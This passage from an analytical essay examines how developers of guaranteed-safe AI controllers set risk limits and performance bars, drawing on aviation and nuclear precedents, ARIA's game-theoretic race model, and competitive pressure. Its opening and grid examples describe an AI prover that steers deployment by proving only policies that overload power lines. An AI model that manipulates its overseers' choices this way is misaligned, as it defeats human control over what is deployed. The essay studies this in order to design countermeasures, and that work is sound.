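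Even suggestions that affect only speed can influence which policy people deploy, because no developer will wait forever for a proof. Suppose all 1,000 grid policies meet the specification in the model, but when time runs out the AI has found proofs only for the five that overload lines. Every proof is correct, but the developer can now choose only among those five, whether by a performance bar, a random draw or bargaining. To make this unlikely, the developer could draw three of the 1,000 policies at random before the proof search begins and deploy nothing if none of the three gets a proof. The AI could then force the choice of one of the five only if the draw included one, which has about a 1.5% chance of happening.

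## Setting the risk level and the performance bar under competition

A developer of a guaranteed-safe controller has to choose the highest acceptable violation probability, ε, and the performance bar. Older industries have decades of experience setting acceptable probabilities of failure. Competitors strongly influence where the developer sets the performance bar.

### How other industries set a limit

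ARIA compared its planned guarantees to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). The aviation limit was based on accident statistics. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that there were about four accidents per million flying hours in the 1970s. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, they caused four accidents per 10 million hours, and the industry aimed for less than one. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, dividing this target among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft allows each to occur at most once in a billion hours.

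The current American figures for large aircraft are in the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*. A manufacturer calculates the average probability of a failure per flight hour by dividing the number of times it expects that failure to occur over the lives of all aircraft of that type by their total flying hours.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
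|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

Nuclear regulators rely less on a single number. Under Part 53, the new American rule for licensing reactors, applicants propose their own overall risk measures and targets, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports one fixed limit, a radiation dose of 25 rem at set boundaries around the plant in a design-basis accident (one the plant must be designed to handle). This limits the severity of an accident but not its frequency. For existing reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one core-damage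 accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

Functional safety covers equipment that must act to prevent an accident, such as an automatic shutdown system in a chemical plant. Engineers work out how much the equipment must reduce the risk. If a plant would explode once in 100 years without the shutdown system, and the tolerable rate is once in 100,000 years, the system may fail at most once in 1,000 times it is needed. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of reliability. For equipment that works continuously, the limit falls from 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁸ at level 4.

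### The evidence for one in a billion

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing before an aircraft enters service. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead combine failure rates they can measure. If two independent parts each fail in 1 of 100,000 one-hour flights, both fail together in 1 of 10 billion.

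This calculation is very sensitive to whether the two parts fail independently. If 1 in 1,000 of the first part's failures has a cause that also disables the second, both fail in about 1 in 100 million flights, which is ten times the limit. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. It also generally does not accept a calculation alone as sufficient evidence that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough.

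The FAA distinguishes errors, which are mistakes in requirements or design, from failures. Manufacturers deal with errors through development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting them. A world model in which overloaded power lines stay cool contains such an error. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for setting tiny limits on random failures, but a poor one for claiming that a world model has only a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

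### Days, years and fleets

ARIA's sample limit of 1 in 10,000 has no unit of time, so how strict it is depends on how long a run lasts. If a run lasts a day, the limit is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which the FAA would allow for a major failure but not a hazardous one. If a run lasts a year, it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is low enough for a hazardous failure but about ten times too high for a catastrophic one.

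The number of controllers matters just as much. If 1,000 controllers each have a violation probability of 10⁻⁴ a day, the expected number of violations in a year is:

1,000 × 365 × 10⁻⁴ = 36.5

A government might instead want at most a 1% chance of any violation in a year. If the violations are independent, the daily probability p for each controller then has to satisfy:

(1 − p)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99

The highest value that works is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, some 3,600 times stricter than the original limit.

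Identical controllers may not fail independently. If all 1,000 controllers always fail together, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ a day, the expected number of violations is still 36.5 a year. But about 96% of years have no violations, and in most of the others all 1,000 fail on a single day. For power grids, 1,000 simultaneous blackouts would be far worse than 36 scattered ones, because no region could help another. A specification for a fleet should therefore also limit the probability of many violations at once.

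### When a smaller ε stops helping

Because a certificate holds only in the model, the real risk also depends on r, the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and h, the violation probability if it is:

real risk ≤ (1 − r) × ε + r × h

In the earlier grid example, there is a 1% chance that overloaded lines overheat and the five exploiting policies fail half the time. The table compares choosing the highest-scoring policy with drawing at random from the top 200, assuming the other policies always have a violation probability of exactly ε.

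| ε | Overall risk with the highest scorer | Overall risk with a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.49% | 1.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.022% |
| 0.0001% | 0.50% | 0.013% |

Tightening ε from 0.01% to 0.0001% barely reduces the maximizer's risk, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possible error in the model. At an ε of 0.01%, switching to the random draw cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20, so the method of selection matters more when the certificate is strict. The developer could also improve the model, since halving the chance of the error would nearly halve the maximizer's remaining risk.

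The 1% is a guess, and a developer will seldom have much evidence for such a figure. But a developer who can't defend a value of r × h below 1 in 1,000 has little reason to prove a bound of 1 in a million, particularly if the stricter limit rules out useful policies.

### The bar as a price

How well a certified controller has to perform depends on the buyer's alternatives. Suppose an uncertified controller would save a grid operator £10m a year, but with a 2% annual chance of an accident that costs £200m. The expected loss from accidents is £4m a year, so the controller is worth £6m a year to an operator who pays their whole cost. A certified controller with negligible risk is the better purchase if it saves more than £6m a year, which is 60% of what the uncertified one saves.

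If the public bears three quarters of the cost of an accident, the uncertified controller is worth £9m to the operator, and the certified one has to save 90% as much. Liability rules can therefore change the performance bar even if the technology stays the same.

Dalrymple's revised thesis for ARIA sets a much lower bar for the approach as a whole. It describes a path on which developers use frontier AI only in systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems can protect humanity against rogue AI. Reaching that point has to take less than 15 years, and certified systems have to deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. Dalrymple argued that, under some plausible assumptions, following this path could then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone.

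### The game behind ARIA's conditions

Appendix B of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) models this competition with two players who each choose either a safe design or mainstream AI. If there is an accident, both players get 0. If a player wins the race with mainstream AI and there is no accident, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.1. Mainstream AI causes an accident 50% of the time and the safe design 0.6% of the time. Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a player who chooses the safe design against mainstream AI wins only 5% of the time.

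If the safe design wins without an accident, it is worth a fraction α of what mainstream AI would have been worth, and the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner. The fraction depends on the number of years T that the restrictions last and on α₀, the share of mainstream AI's value that certified systems deliver during those years:

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

Here γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts each year's value by an interest rate of 5.33%. In the scenario that ARIA calls reality after a successful programme, T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%, so α is about 66%. The expected payoffs to a player are:

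| Player's choice | If the other chooses safe | If the other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the choice they expect from the other, so both choosing safety and both choosing mainstream AI are equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these payoffs, safety is the better choice only for a player who is at least about 57% confident that the other will choose it too.

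With ARIA's other parameters, the game is a stag hunt only if α is above about 50.5%. Between 27.8% and 50.5% it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both chose safety, but each gains by defecting. Below 27.8% it is a deadlock, in which both prefer the race.

The two conditions are a good rule of thumb, but they don't quite guarantee a stag hunt. At exactly 15 years and 5%, α is 48.6%, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Even 14.5 years and 6%, which meet both conditions, narrowly fail to produce a stag hunt.

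The written description of the thesis's figure is also inconsistent. According to the description, a stag hunt requires at least 50% economic competitiveness, yet two points with only 6% and 20% are placed in the stag hunt region. The points fit the formula, which gives an α of 54% for 13 years and 6%, and 68% for 10 years and 20%. The most likely explanation is that the description gives thresholds for α, the overall value, as if they applied to α₀, the value during the restrictions.

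The formula also shows that time matters far more than interim performance.

| Years of restrictions | Lowest α₀ that makes the game a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 0% |
| 15 | 9% |
| 20 | 23% |
| 30 | 37% |

If the restrictions last 10 years, the game would still be a stag hunt even if certified systems earned nothing in the meantime. Players who cooperate can therefore easily accept the value they lose by satisficing. If satisficing reduced the interim value in ARIA's scenario by a tenth, α would fall only from 66.3% to 65.7%.

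The result is more sensitive to how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. ARIA set the risk of an accident at 50%, as the least confident estimate. If both players put it below about 34%, even ARIA's successful scenario becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Another race model, in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, can also end in deadlock when the players think catastrophe is very unlikely and value winning more than they fear losing.

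### How rivals raise the bar

Two governments may be able to keep the performance bar low by agreement, but companies competing for the same customers may not. In the grid example, raising the bar from 80 to 94 cuts the number of qualifying policies from 337 to 27, which raises the chance of drawing one of the five exploiting policies from 1.5% to 19%.

Each increase in the bar can look small. A company that offers a score of 88 loses the contract to one that offers 90, so it offers 91 the next time. A company that draws at random from the top fraction of policies faces the same pressure to narrow that fraction. The bar can also jump if one rival maximizes in the same faulty model and advertises a score of 100. If a buyer then wants every bid to come within four points of the best, the bar becomes 96, and only the five exploiting policies clear it.

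The effect of competition depends heavily on how the buyer measures performance. If the contract goes to the best result in a shared simulator, competition rewards policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. If bidders are tested on real equipment, a policy that scored well because the simulator treated lines as cooler than they are may do badly, though a trial can miss an error that only matters on a few hot days a year.

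A strict limit on ε doesn't relieve the pressure, because companies can still reach a high bar through unmodelled risks.

### Where buyers lack reliability

Certified controllers could also outcompete uncertified ones without matching their best score. One of Dalrymple's criteria for early applications was that unreliability should already be a serious barrier to using AI there. He had in mind critical infrastructure and business uses beyond entertainment, media, advertising and sales. Ammann similarly argues that when people can't verify AI's work, they suffer security incidents and miss out on useful applications that nobody trusts enough to adopt.

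If grid operators refuse to use any uncertified controller, a certified one has to beat only their present practice. Suppose present practice scores 85. About 226 of the 1,000 policies clear that bar, and a random choice among them has only a 2.2% chance of picking one of the five. This is a strong argument for starting in safety-critical industries. British grid operators, for example, had avoided reinforcement learning because it came without guarantees.

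The advantage may not last. Once several suppliers have certificates, reliability sets them apart only from uncertified rivals, and they have to compete with each other on performance again.

There is some evidence that verified components can work in demanding settings. Ammann mentions a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a government paid for that programme, so it shows little about what companies would buy. Dalrymple's goal of getting an organization to maintain a certified AI system in everyday production would have been a better test. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann still treats such applications as something to demonstrate.

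### What happened in 2025 and 2026

ARIA's expectations moved towards the competitive view. In November 2025, ARIA changed direction because of rapid AI progress but said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. By May 2026, Ammann had come to doubt that an international consensus on gatekeepers would form in time.

ARIA's game doesn't clearly predict this. Faster progress makes unconstrained AI more valuable, which lowers the share of that value certified systems can deliver. But if AI also speeds up modelling and proofs, the restrictions can end sooner, which has a larger effect in the formula. The game leaves out whether the players can agree before one of them builds dangerous AI, and Ammann's word "timely" suggests that reaching agreement in time became the problem. Her judgement is informed, but she doesn't report any failed negotiations, so it is weak evidence about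 why agreement is hard.

Cooperation also requires each side to believe that the other will comply. Dalrymple wanted a shared platform where countries and companies could check certificates for one another's AI systems. That could raise a player's confidence above the 57% needed in ARIA's scenario. However, a certificate for one system can't prove that its owner has no uncertified systems.

Developers' commitments can depend on their rivals too. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for its most capable models. OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the change publicly. The clause is direct evidence that a leading developer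 thought competition could justify different safeguards, although it only reserves the right to change the requirements and doesn't itself weaken them.

A legal requirement that applied to every rival could remove some of this pressure. One proposal would require developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple planned to contribute to work on safety cases by Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. A certificate could supply part of the evidence, though Ammann acknowledges Dickson's point that a proof may be about some other system.

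Part 53 is a useful comparison because it lets applicants argue for their own risk targets and leaves the regulator to judge them. Industry can still influence the rules. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, some critics had called earlier drafts too rigid, and changes in the final version included one to a proposal on health objectives. These changes didn't necessarily make the rule less safe, since a rigid rule can also block safer designs.

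A safety case that covers only ε would leave companies free to compete on performance. To preserve the protection that a random draw provides, a regulator would also have to set a minimum number of policies in the draw and check that they differ substantially, because a company could otherwise meet the minimum with near-copies of its highest-scoring policy.
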